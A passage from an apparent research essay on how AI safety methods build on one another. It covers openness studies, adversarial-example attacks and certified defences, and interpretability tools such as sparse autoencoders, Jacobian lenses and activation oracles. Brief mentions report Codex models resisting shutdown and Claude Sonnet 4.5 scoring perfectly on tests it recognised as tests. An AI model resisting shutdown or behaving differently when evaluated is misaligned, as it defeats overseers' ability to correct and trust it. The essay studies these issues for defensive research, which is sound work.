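| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people took part when code was open, and they reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 for those working in secret. Yet their best programs were much better. Almost all active participants read other people's code, averaging 34 submissions each, and their scores rose together as they adopted one another's improvements. The scores of people working in secret rose and fell with no common pattern.

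The best programs written in the open group benefited from sharing, but the typical program there scored no higher than the typical program written in secret.

The open group also tried fewer combinations of techniques. Three experts who read the code counted 19, compared with 27 in the hidden group. Boudreau and Lakhani think people converged on whatever was already scoring well, and every open submission did use one of the more promising approaches. But the open group made less than a third as many submissions, so some of the difference may come from lower effort. It tried more combinations per submission than the hidden group did.

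Effort may have fallen mainly because the open group's prizes for finishing in the top five were half as large, rather than because of openness itself. The other half of the prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners credited. Dividing the money differently might have kept more people working.

Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version of their experiment only once, and they warn against concluding that open code generally produces better solutions. They are more confident that sharing unfinished work speeds progress along known lines but weakens incentives and narrows the search. A policy summary of the experiment suggests sharing work early if an effective solution is already known and only at the end if none exists.

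Openness reduced the variety of approaches in the contest but increased the variety of research among the mouse researchers. This is probably because the programmers were all trying to maximise the same score on the same problem, so seeing a good solution gave them a reason to copy it. A mouse is a tool that cancer and immunology laboratories can use for different purposes. Releasing a tool may therefore encourage variety, whereas publishing the current best answer may discourage it.

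Of the three studies of openness, the contest comes closest to testing understanding, because a competent programmer can read source code and see what it does. But the groups differed in whether they could see other people's code, and nobody tested whether the participants understood it. Somebody could have pasted in a faster routine without knowing why it was faster. To separate the effect of understanding from the effect of access, Boudreau and Lakhani would have needed a group that could run and combine other people's programs but not read them.

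### Access and understanding as separate causes

Later researchers can build on a method only if they can get it, run it and change it. They may also need to know why it works. A method can meet either condition without the other. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe is public but opaque. The COMPAS score is secret, though Rudin thinks it is simple enough to understand.

The word "open" tends to blur the difference between a method being legible and being published. When people say that a legible method is better for science because others can build on it, they often partly mean that its makers published it. An opaque method can be published too.

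Of the two causes, access has much better support. Furman and Stern, and Murray and colleagues, each studied a change in access that had little to do with the quality of the work, and found that reuse rose by between 30% and 135% relative to a control group. Boudreau and Lakhani assigned access at random. The evidence for understanding consists of histories such as Mokyr's, which are persuasive about particular techniques but have no control group. In the one experiment here designed to pass on understanding, most people received poor theories and there was no clear benefit.

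That ranking reflects how well people have tested the two causes, which may not match how much they matter. The studies of cells and mice could not have detected an effect of understanding, because what scientists knew about the materials stayed the same throughout. If somebody had explained one group of cell lines but not another, the difference might have been larger than 135% or close to zero.

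Understanding may also be part of why access helped. A biologist who orders a Cre-lox mouse generally knows which gene its makers altered and can work out what experiment it would suit. Without that knowledge, a free mouse would be much less useful. Furman and Stern's results may reflect something similar. Citations from papers that spanned several fields rose by more than 150%, while citations from papers in a single field fell slightly. They think certified materials are most valuable in complicated projects, where one doubtful ingredient can ruin everything else.

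The HeLa contamination shows that access to research materials can spread errors when nobody checks the materials. Laboratories shared the mislabelled cells for years, wrote papers about them and cited one another. By the measures in these studies, that would look like healthy cumulative research, because citation counts measure whether a result was used, not whether it was right. Someone had to check the cells' identity to discover the problem.

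Machine learning has similar problems. To find the error in the published deception probe's cut-off, Cooney and colleagues needed access to its code, but they also needed to know what the code was supposed to do. (Whether other teams can repeat machine-learning results at all is a large subject of its own.)

### How far this carries over to AI safety

Access is more useful in AI than it was in the older cases because a trained network is a file that can be copied exactly, even if nobody understands it. The skills that Harris described moved between countries only when people did, and cells can die or become contaminated in the post. An opaque AI method can therefore be easier to share than most techniques in the history of technology.

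A probe trained on one AI model is of little use on a new one, because the new model arranges its activations differently. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' work, the parts that carried over between models were the labelled data and the training procedure, both of which people could follow. Perhaps an opaque method is easiest to build on when people can understand the data and procedure used to produce it.

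For many safety researchers, lack of access to models is a more immediate obstacle than lack of theory. A better theory of neural networks would not have helped the Google DeepMind team explain why some Codex models resisted shutdown, because those models were closed to the team. If the mouse study is any guide, opening models and tools to outsiders would attract people new to these problems and lead to research that current users have not considered. This guess assumes that outsiders have the money and computing power to use the models and tools.

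Judging by the contest, laboratories probably gain from sharing their classifiers for weapons prompts early, because workable solutions to that problem are already known. No one has a workable way to prove that a model is not deceiving its overseers, so on that problem a field might do better if several teams worked separately for a while, even though each would progress more slowly. This is only a suggestion to try out, since it rests on one run of one contest.

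The wheel experiment applies only partly to AI safety research, because its participants had advantages that safety researchers lack. They learned the true speed of every wheel within about half a minute. Their pay depended on the same wheel they were improving. When a wheel failed to roll, they lost only one attempt and a little money. Under those conditions, people can make a lot of progress by keeping what works. Much of ordinary machine learning offers similar conditions, which may be why the field could thrive on what Rahimi called alchemy.

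Safety researchers seldom get such clear feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on tests that it had recognised as tests, which is like a stopwatch showing whatever speed the experimenter hoped to see. A chain of participants using that stopwatch would keep the wrong wheels and pass them on. To notice the fault, someone would need at least some theory of how fast such a wheel could plausibly go.

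The Lille researchers also never changed the track. Gao's case for understanding depends on future AI systems being unlike present ones, and Mokyr's strongest claims are about what happens to a technique when circumstances change. A direct test would give some teams a working method and others the same method with a tested explanation of it, then change the system it is used on and see which teams notice that the method has stopped working and which can repair it. Neither the wheel experiment nor the studies of openness did this. The test would be fairly easy to run for AI, since researchers can already train a detector on one model, give it to teams with or without an explanation of what it responds to, and replace the model a month later.

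## Defences against adversarial examples: proofs compared with trial and error

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. An attacker who can inspect an image classifier can usually alter a picture of a cat so slightly that people still see a cat but the classifier labels it guacamole. Researchers have spent more than ten years improving both defences backed by proofs and defences backed only by test results.

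Researchers usually limit the size of the change in one of two ways. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no pixel value may move by more than a set amount, often 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed a set amount, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 limit of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

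An *empirical defence* is supported only by tests in which known attacks failed. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no change within a set limit can alter the classifier's answer on a given input.

### Nine defences under stronger testing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine uncertified defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. Seven of these defences only made adversarial examples harder for the usual attacks to find, without eliminating them. Stronger attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

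Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later defeated thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the inventors had tried to design attacks against their own work. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

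A defence could fail even when there was a sensible explanation of why it should work. One that failed in 2018 cleaned up each image before classifying it, which should have removed an attacker's changes, but Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Their explanation of why the original tests had missed the problem was more useful, and they turned it into a list of warning signs that other teams could check for. For example, if a weak attack succeeds more often than a strong one, the strong one has probably got stuck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) later set out general principles for testing defences.

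Even with better testing, a defender has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. A proof can rule out all of them, at least within the limit it covers.

### How randomised smoothing works

Many early certified defences analysed the network itself, for instance by working out layer by layer how far a small change in the input could spread. None of them could cope with networks big enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a method that doesn't look inside the network at all:

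1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the network classify every copy, and take the majority vote as the answer.
3. From the vote, calculate a cautious lower bound p_A on how often the winning class would come up in the long run, and an upper bound p_B for any other class.
4. Calculate the radius R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

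No change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the majority answer.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share for "cat" is at least 98.9%, which leaves at most 1.1% for any other class. Applying Φ⁻¹ to these two shares gives 2.29 and −2.29, so R is 0.125 × 4.58, or about 0.57. If only 90,000 copies were classified as "cat", R would be about 0.32. If all 100,000 were, R would still be only about 0.95, because 100,000 samples can't rule out a rare wrong answer.

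The proof is based on the worst possible network. When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps the original cloud. Of all the classifiers that could have produced the original vote, the one that loses the most votes from this shift divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even that classifier keeps its majority until the shift reaches R, so the real network must do at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

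The theorem, in their words, "assumes nothing about" the network. The certified defence that scaled to large networks was the one that did not rely on analysing them. A competent outsider can check the whole argument without knowing what the network has learned. But the network's workings remain opaque, so this is quite different from the understanding that Gao wants.

Randomised smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the network has to recognise noisy pictures. With σ at 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered ImageNet images. With σ at 1, which allows larger radii, it was right on 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, whereas classifying it from 100 noisy copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

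### From 16% to 71%

The idea came from privacy research. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer and colleagues took mathematics that limits how much one person's record can affect a published result and used it to limit how much a small change to an image can affect its classification. Cohen and colleagues then tightened this guarantee as far as possible.

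Later researchers kept the proof but changed the network. In 2019 Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, the main empirical defence, to the network that does the voting. In 2020 Salman and another group put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier did not need retraining. In 2021 Lee tried an early relative of today's image generators as the denoiser. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an off-the-shelf diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, with an off-the-shelf standard classifier.

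They list the share of ImageNet images that each method classified correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5:

| Method | Year | Certified at radius 0.5 | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 2018 | 16% | 33% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing plus adversarial training | 2019 | 56% | 65% |
| Purpose-built denoiser | 2020 | 33% | 60% |
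| Lee's denoiser | 2021 | 41% | not given |
| Off-the-shelf diffusion model | 2022 | 71.1% | 82.8% |

The better proof can't explain all of the first jump, because Lecuyer and colleagues' classifier got only 33% of unaltered images right, and no proof could have certified more than that. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images and Carlini and colleagues 1,000.

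In 2020 the denoiser approach looked like a step backwards, scoring 33% against 56%. Anyone who funded methods by their current score would have dropped it. But the denoiser could be replaced, and two years later people working on image generation had built a much better one. Carlini and colleagues wrote that their method needed no new technical ideas, and it fits in under 15 lines of code. They also found that a denoiser trained on a wide range of noise levels beat one trained only on the level in use. On a smaller dataset, with σ at 0.5, the classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of images cleaned by the general denoiser and 60.1% of those cleaned by the specialised one.

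The gain disappears at large radii. At a radius of 3, the off-the-shelf method certified 13.1% of ImageNet images, while the best specially trained method certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect this is because diffusion models add false details when an image is very noisy.

Researchers are still adding to this work. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same kind of diffusion model and classifier as Carlini and colleagues, and *RRISE* (2026) is meant to speed up certification when many images go through one model. Other teams have applied the method to new threats. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) protects against attackers who change labels in the training data, and *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes parts of the input instead of adding noise.

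### Adversarial training without a guarantee

*Adversarial training* is also simple to describe. For each training image x with label y, the developer searches for the permitted change δ that makes the network's error L as large as possible, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

average over the training images of [ largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any permitted δ ]

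A typical search takes ten steps, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual. Nothing guarantees that the search finds the worst change, or that the trained network will resist a better attack.

Yet this defence survived the 2018 review. A version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, under an ℓ∞ limit of about 8 steps. Later attacks cut that to 44.04%, but newer versions score much higher on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. A 2019 method that added unlabelled images scores 59.53%, a 2021 method that added 100 million synthetic images scores 66.10%, and a 2023 method that made its synthetic images with a better diffusion model scores 70.69%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the current record, 73.71%, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).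 They reused other teams' training objective, weight averaging and image generators, and trained on 300 million synthetic images.

The trial-and-error approach also produced some theory. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted equations that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of data. They used the equations to show that earlier teams had used computing power inefficiently, which helped Bartoldson's team set the record. The equations don't explain why a trained network resists any particular attack.

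Shared testing was essential to this progress. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a common evaluation with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and a library of trained models that anyone can download. Its entry rules exclude some designs that often only make attacks harder to carry out, unless they come with a proof. The lesson of 2018 thus became part of the benchmark. (Benchmarks as shared infrastructure are a subject of their own.)

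The standard test still overstates the robustness of some defences. A method called MeanSparse, applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' model, scored 75.28% and seemed to set a new record. An attack tailored to it cut the score to 73.10%, lower than that of the model it was meant to improve. A tailored attack also cut another defence's score from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench's maintainers record the lowest known score for each model and invite outsiders to submit attacks that lower it further.

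### How far apart the two approaches are

Proofs and tests are often scored under different limits on how much an image can be altered, but one comparison is fairly close. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models averaged 76.4% accuracy under attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues' best certified accuracy at that limit was 65.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost equal, at 91.8% for the adversarially trained models and 91.2% for the certified one.

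The 11-point gap partly reflects the limits of what people can prove. A tested score can only fall as attacks improve, whereas a certified score is a minimum, so the smoothed classifier may be more robust than its score. *CTBENCH* (2024) gives an extreme example with handwritten digits and a small ℓ∞ limit. The best adversarially trained network scored 98.95% under attack, but almost none of its answers could be certified. A network trained for certification had 98.52% of its answers certified, less than half a point below the first network's score under attack.

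Provable defences lose much more accuracy on harder tasks. One provably robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, very close to its tested accuracy of 32.64% under attack. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, while adversarially trained networks from about the same time scored nearly 60% under attack.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, a loss that papers seldom report. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On average, the robust models lost 7.6 percentage points of this accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8-step limit, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

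Neither approach has solved the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that tested robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. In a small study, they found that people also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer looked like their labels. It took people looking at the pictures to discover that some of the errors counted against networks were ones that people make too.

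*Contract And Conquer* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the strongest defence in tests and randomised smoothing as offering the best guarantees.

### What later teams were able to reuse

In both approaches, later work built on earlier work and gained a lot from diffusion models that other people had built to generate pictures. Later teams mostly reused things they could follow. Those working on proofs reused a theorem and a way of combining networks, while those working by trial and error reused a training recipe, datasets and tests. Nobody in either group could explain how the networks themselves told cats from dogs. This history is therefore good evidence that clear, published procedures help research build on earlier work, but much weaker evidence that researchers need to understand a network to make it safer.

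Because Cohen and colleagues' 49% rests on a proof, it is as sound now as it was in 2019, and later teams could build on it without checking it again. Tests gave empirical defences no such guarantee. About thirty defences that had been published as progress failed in the three reviews, and anyone who built on them was wasting effort. Progress in adversarial training began to accumulate reliably once researchers had tests they could mostly trust, and those tests came from people who worked out why earlier ones had failed.

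### Threats outside the proofs

A certificate covers only the changes it was written for, and those are tiny. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, moves each colour value by about a third of one step out of 255. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people can't see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out that researchers have also attacked certified defences. An attack can succeed without contradicting the proof by using a larger change than the proof covers.

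Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), from the University of Florida, describes how plain black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. The stripes are visible to anyone, but certificates that cover only small changes to an input do not apply to them.

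Researchers had made much the same point years earlier. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the problem of small input changes the fruit fly of the subject, meaning that it is clear, difficult and good for basic research but not a practical security problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for security reasons to give at least one realistic case in which an attacker would follow them.

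Defenders of certification reply in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement for any system used where security matters, and that proofs end the cycle of defences and new attacks. That seems right for changes within the limit a proof covers. But in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) worry that users will take "guaranteed" to mean more than it does, which could make a certified system riskier than one whose users know it is fallible.

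The mismatch is worse for language models. Limiting the size of a change makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the original picture. But a chatbot should never explain how to build a weapon, whatever form the request takes, so there is no original request to measure a change against. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, add that people still find better attacks on language models than automated searches do, and that nobody has a formal definition of harmful output. Developers therefore depend on safeguards tested by experiment, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

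Researchers have partly extended smoothing to models that handle both pictures and text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies these models against changes to the picture but not to the text. The standard method was also designed for classification, not for generating text, and it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, which is impractical for a large model. The theorem has been easy to extend to new networks and new kinds of noise, but much harder to extend to attackers who can type anything.

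Rando and colleagues want researchers whose aim is scientific understanding to work on narrow, formal problems like this one, even though a decade of work has not solved it. On such problems, researchers can at least measure progress and compare methods. Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving the vaguer problem of securing a language model if researchers can't solve the carefully defined one. Researchers seeking understanding could also define a narrow problem for language models, such as resisting attacks that add only a fixed number of words. A solution would protect a deployed chatbot only from attackers who kept to that limit.

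## What tools for reading model internals have added to one another

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network does things such as telling a cat from a dog. Researchers who built defences against adversarial examples never had to explain this, so the history of interpretability tools is a more direct test of whether understanding accumulates. The three main families of these tools for language models are sparse autoencoders, lenses and activation verbalisers. Researchers had already learned from saliency maps, an older tool for image classifiers, that an explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong.

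### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that shows which pixels influenced a classifier's answer. The simplest version calculates the gradient ∂s/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ, which is how fast the network's score s for "dog" would change if that pixel became brighter. These maps look speckled, so researchers invented variants that look cleaner. One variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network and produces crisp outlines of the dog.

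In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that explains a network's decisions should change a great deal when the network has learned nothing useful. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when most of the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

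A student can follow every step of guided backpropagation, and anyone can read the picture it produces, but the picture was not a faithful explanation of the network. Adebayo and colleagues discovered this with an experiment that needed no theory of how the network worked.

Later researchers got at least as much use from the test as from the saliency maps. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik et al. ran a similar check on a tool that describes a language model's computation as a sparse set of connections. They applied the tool to a trained model and to the same model with random weights, and found more sparsity in the trained one. This suggests that the model learned the structure and that the tool did not simply impose it. Barez and colleagues note that a 2019 dispute over whether a transformer's attention patterns explain its answers echoed the earlier one about saliency maps.

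### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The most popular explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as its own direction in the activations, and that these directions overlap. If so, researchers have to separate the directions before they can read the activations.

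A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this. It takes an activation h, which is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and computes a much longer list of feature strengths f. It then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

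‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The other term, weighted by λ, penalizes the network for using features, so it learns to leave most of them at zero. Many later versions limit the number of active features directly. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and label the feature.

The formula has no term for meaning. Suppose an SAE can describe an activation with a few features, leaving an error of 0.5 and a total strength of 2, or with many features, leaving an error of 0.2 and a total strength of 6. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.8, so training favours the short description. If λ is 0.05, the losses are 0.6 and 0.5, so training favours the long one. The features that researchers label therefore depend partly on their choice of λ.

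The mathematics for extracting features from models came from decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Many hoped for a nearly complete dictionary of a model's concepts, which people could search for signs of deception and use to trace how one feature leads to another.

In early 2025, three groups published comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods, and the simpler methods generally did as well or better. One group, the Google DeepMind team, tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations outperformed the team's classifiers built on SAE features, which did not generalize any better. The team later dropped its goal of complete reverse-engineering.

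In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions where they ought to help a classifier, such as scarce data, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. They asked whether a practitioner who picks whichever of several standard methods does best in validation would get better results by adding a probe on SAE features to the options. The extra option did not consistently help. SAEs seemed good at exposing bad labels and misleading cues in datasets, but simpler methods could expose them too.

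AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, tests steering as well as concept detection. Prompting the model steered it better than any method that changed its activations. The difference between the average activations with and without a concept, which takes a line or two of code to compute, worked best for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

Defenders of SAEs reply that all of these tests used concepts that researchers had already named. Someone who can collect examples of harmful requests doesn't need an SAE's unlabelled features to detect them. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. That seems fair, but it makes SAEs harder to evaluate, since a discovery counts in their favour only if a simpler method would have missed it. Other researchers argued that SAEs work much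 better for steering models if people choose features by their effect on the model's output.

SAEs are also hard to build on because their features can change from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values, and many of the features came out different. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of SAEs, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and broad features that split into narrower ones. If one team labels thousands of features, many of those labels won't apply to an SAE that another team trains. Google DeepMind and others have released trained SAEs so that everyone can study the same set of features, though that set may still depend on the random values used in training.

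SAE work has continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages over a turn of conversation. The research also produced techniques such as transcoders, which apply the same idea to a model's computations instead of its activations, and it gave researchers experience. Kantamneni, for example, went on to help develop the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders at Anthropic.

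### Lenses

Lenses make use of the way a transformer produces its output. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. After the final layer, the model rescales this list and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In August 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied that last step to activations from earlier layers of GPT models. This is the *logit lens*:

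softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the activation at some layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The calculation needs no training, because the model already contains W_U. The words it produced made intuitive sense and seemed to move gradually toward the model's next word.

The logit lens assumes that a number means the same thing in an early layer as in the last one, which is often false. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called the method "often brittle" in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Their *tuned lens* passes h through a matrix and an offset, trained separately for each layer to make the reading match the model's final prediction.

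More than three years later, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to see the steps in a model's reasoning that it doesn't write down. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model can answer "eight" straight away, but it presumably has to represent a spider first.

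A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation moves when someone nudges each input. If raising one number at layer 20 by 0.01 raises some number at the final layer by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, over every position t in the text, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

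The lens then applies this average before the model's own output step:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging over prompts matters because, on a single prompt, an activation might lead to a word only because of that prompt's context. If J_ℓ leaves every activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

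Gurnee and colleagues could also explain why the tuned lens was poor at this job. On prompts that needed an unwritten intermediate step, it tended to skip ahead to the final answer. Belrose's team had trained it to match the final answer, so a better score on that objective did not make it better at showing the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues found the older, untrained logit lens more useful for inspecting those steps.

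Researchers tested the J-lens by both reading and changing activations. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the activation with a rugby component of equal size, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, the model silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at successive layers.

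Across many trials of the naming task, such swaps put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The team then took a more general representation of each concept and split it in two. The part that J-lens directions could express held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder, scaled up to the same size, worked 5% of the time. Saliency maps had no such evidence to support them in 2018. However, the J-lens evidence mainly concerns what a model can report, and words from the lens never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in activations.

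The J-lens has led to at least one new training method. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks silently with the same representations it uses for speaking, training it in what to say might change how it thinks. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens's output, and removing the corresponding representations mostly undid the improvement. Olah had hoped researchers would design methods deliberately in this way, using an explanation to devise a method and the results to test the explanation. So far the example comes from the same team that proposed the explanation.

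Other people improved the lens within about three months.

| Lens | Date | What it applies to the activation before the model's output step |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | August 2020 | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | March 2023 | A matrix and an offset, trained to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | The layer's average effect on the final layer |
| R-lens | Between July and October 2026 | The same average, calculated with modified gradients |
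| J++ lens | October 2026 | A weighted combination of averages for separate groups of activations |

In roughly the first third of a model, the J-lens gives mostly meaningless words. The researchers behind the R-lens, who posted their work on the forum LessWrong, suspected that errors build up as the calculation works backwards through many layers. They borrowed a remedy from saliency maps called layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats certain factors as constants during the backward calculation. The model itself runs as before. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of matched lenses, only the gradients differ, so they account for any difference between the J-lens and R-lens readings.

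The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. For the misspelling "aganst" in one model, the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never found it at that position. Gurnee and colleagues had taken the lack of coherent words in early layers as a sign of how the model is organised. The R-lens found coherent words there, so at least part of that pattern came from the J-lens itself. Other researchers could discover this because the J-lens is an explicit calculation whose likely errors they could identify and reduce.

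Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then adopted the R-lens's modification and added two of their own to make the J++ lens. Some positions in a text contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so they sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, calculated a Jacobian for each cluster, and learned how much weight to give each one. In practice the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The second addition filters out spurious words. The J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens did. It is still one matrix per layer, so software written for the J-lens can use it without changes.

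Outsiders have also reproduced the J-lens and built on it. One reproduced it from the written description in a few hundred lines of code on a Mac, and published the result as *JLence*. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) ran the lens in reverse on a laptop, turning a few words into a vector that steers a small model. This worked well for simple behaviour, such as writing in capitals, but was brittle for behaviour that a few words can't capture. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent run six further experiments almost on its own. By late November 2026 there were enough variants for a family tree, which mischief (2026) drew in *the logit lens zoo*.

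The method's simplicity probably contributed to this speed, but we can't tell from the dates alone by how much. The logit lens is simpler still, yet two and a half years passed between it and the tuned lens. By 2026 the field was also larger, and researchers had AI systems to write their code and ready-made J-lenses on Neuronpedia.

Some outside work has been critical. An attempt to repeat the result on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, failed. The J-lens ranked the correct next word lower than the logit lens did at every layer tested, and fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that lenses fitted on English text and on Chinese text name different languages for the same activation, so a user with only one lens might conclude that the model "thinks" in English. It proposes breaking W_U into sparse features, which requires no text.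 The same feature then ranked first under both lenses for 77 of 80 prompts.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda accepts the paper's main claims after replicating the core ones with colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the J-lens to have some practical use, such as generating hypotheses about why a model behaved oddly during an audit, but also to be limited.

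### Activation verbalisers

A lens produces lists of single words, and an SAE produces features that someone has to interpret. An activation verbaliser is a language model that writes its own interpretation in sentences.

*Activation oracles*, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, answer questions about another model's activations. A user inserts the activations into the oracle's input and asks, for example, whether the model they came from is hiding something. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, such as what instructions the model had received, and it must then generalize to questions whose answers are harder to check. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that researchers had trained to have secrets or hidden tendencies, and the best oracles matched or outperformed earlier tools for reading activations.

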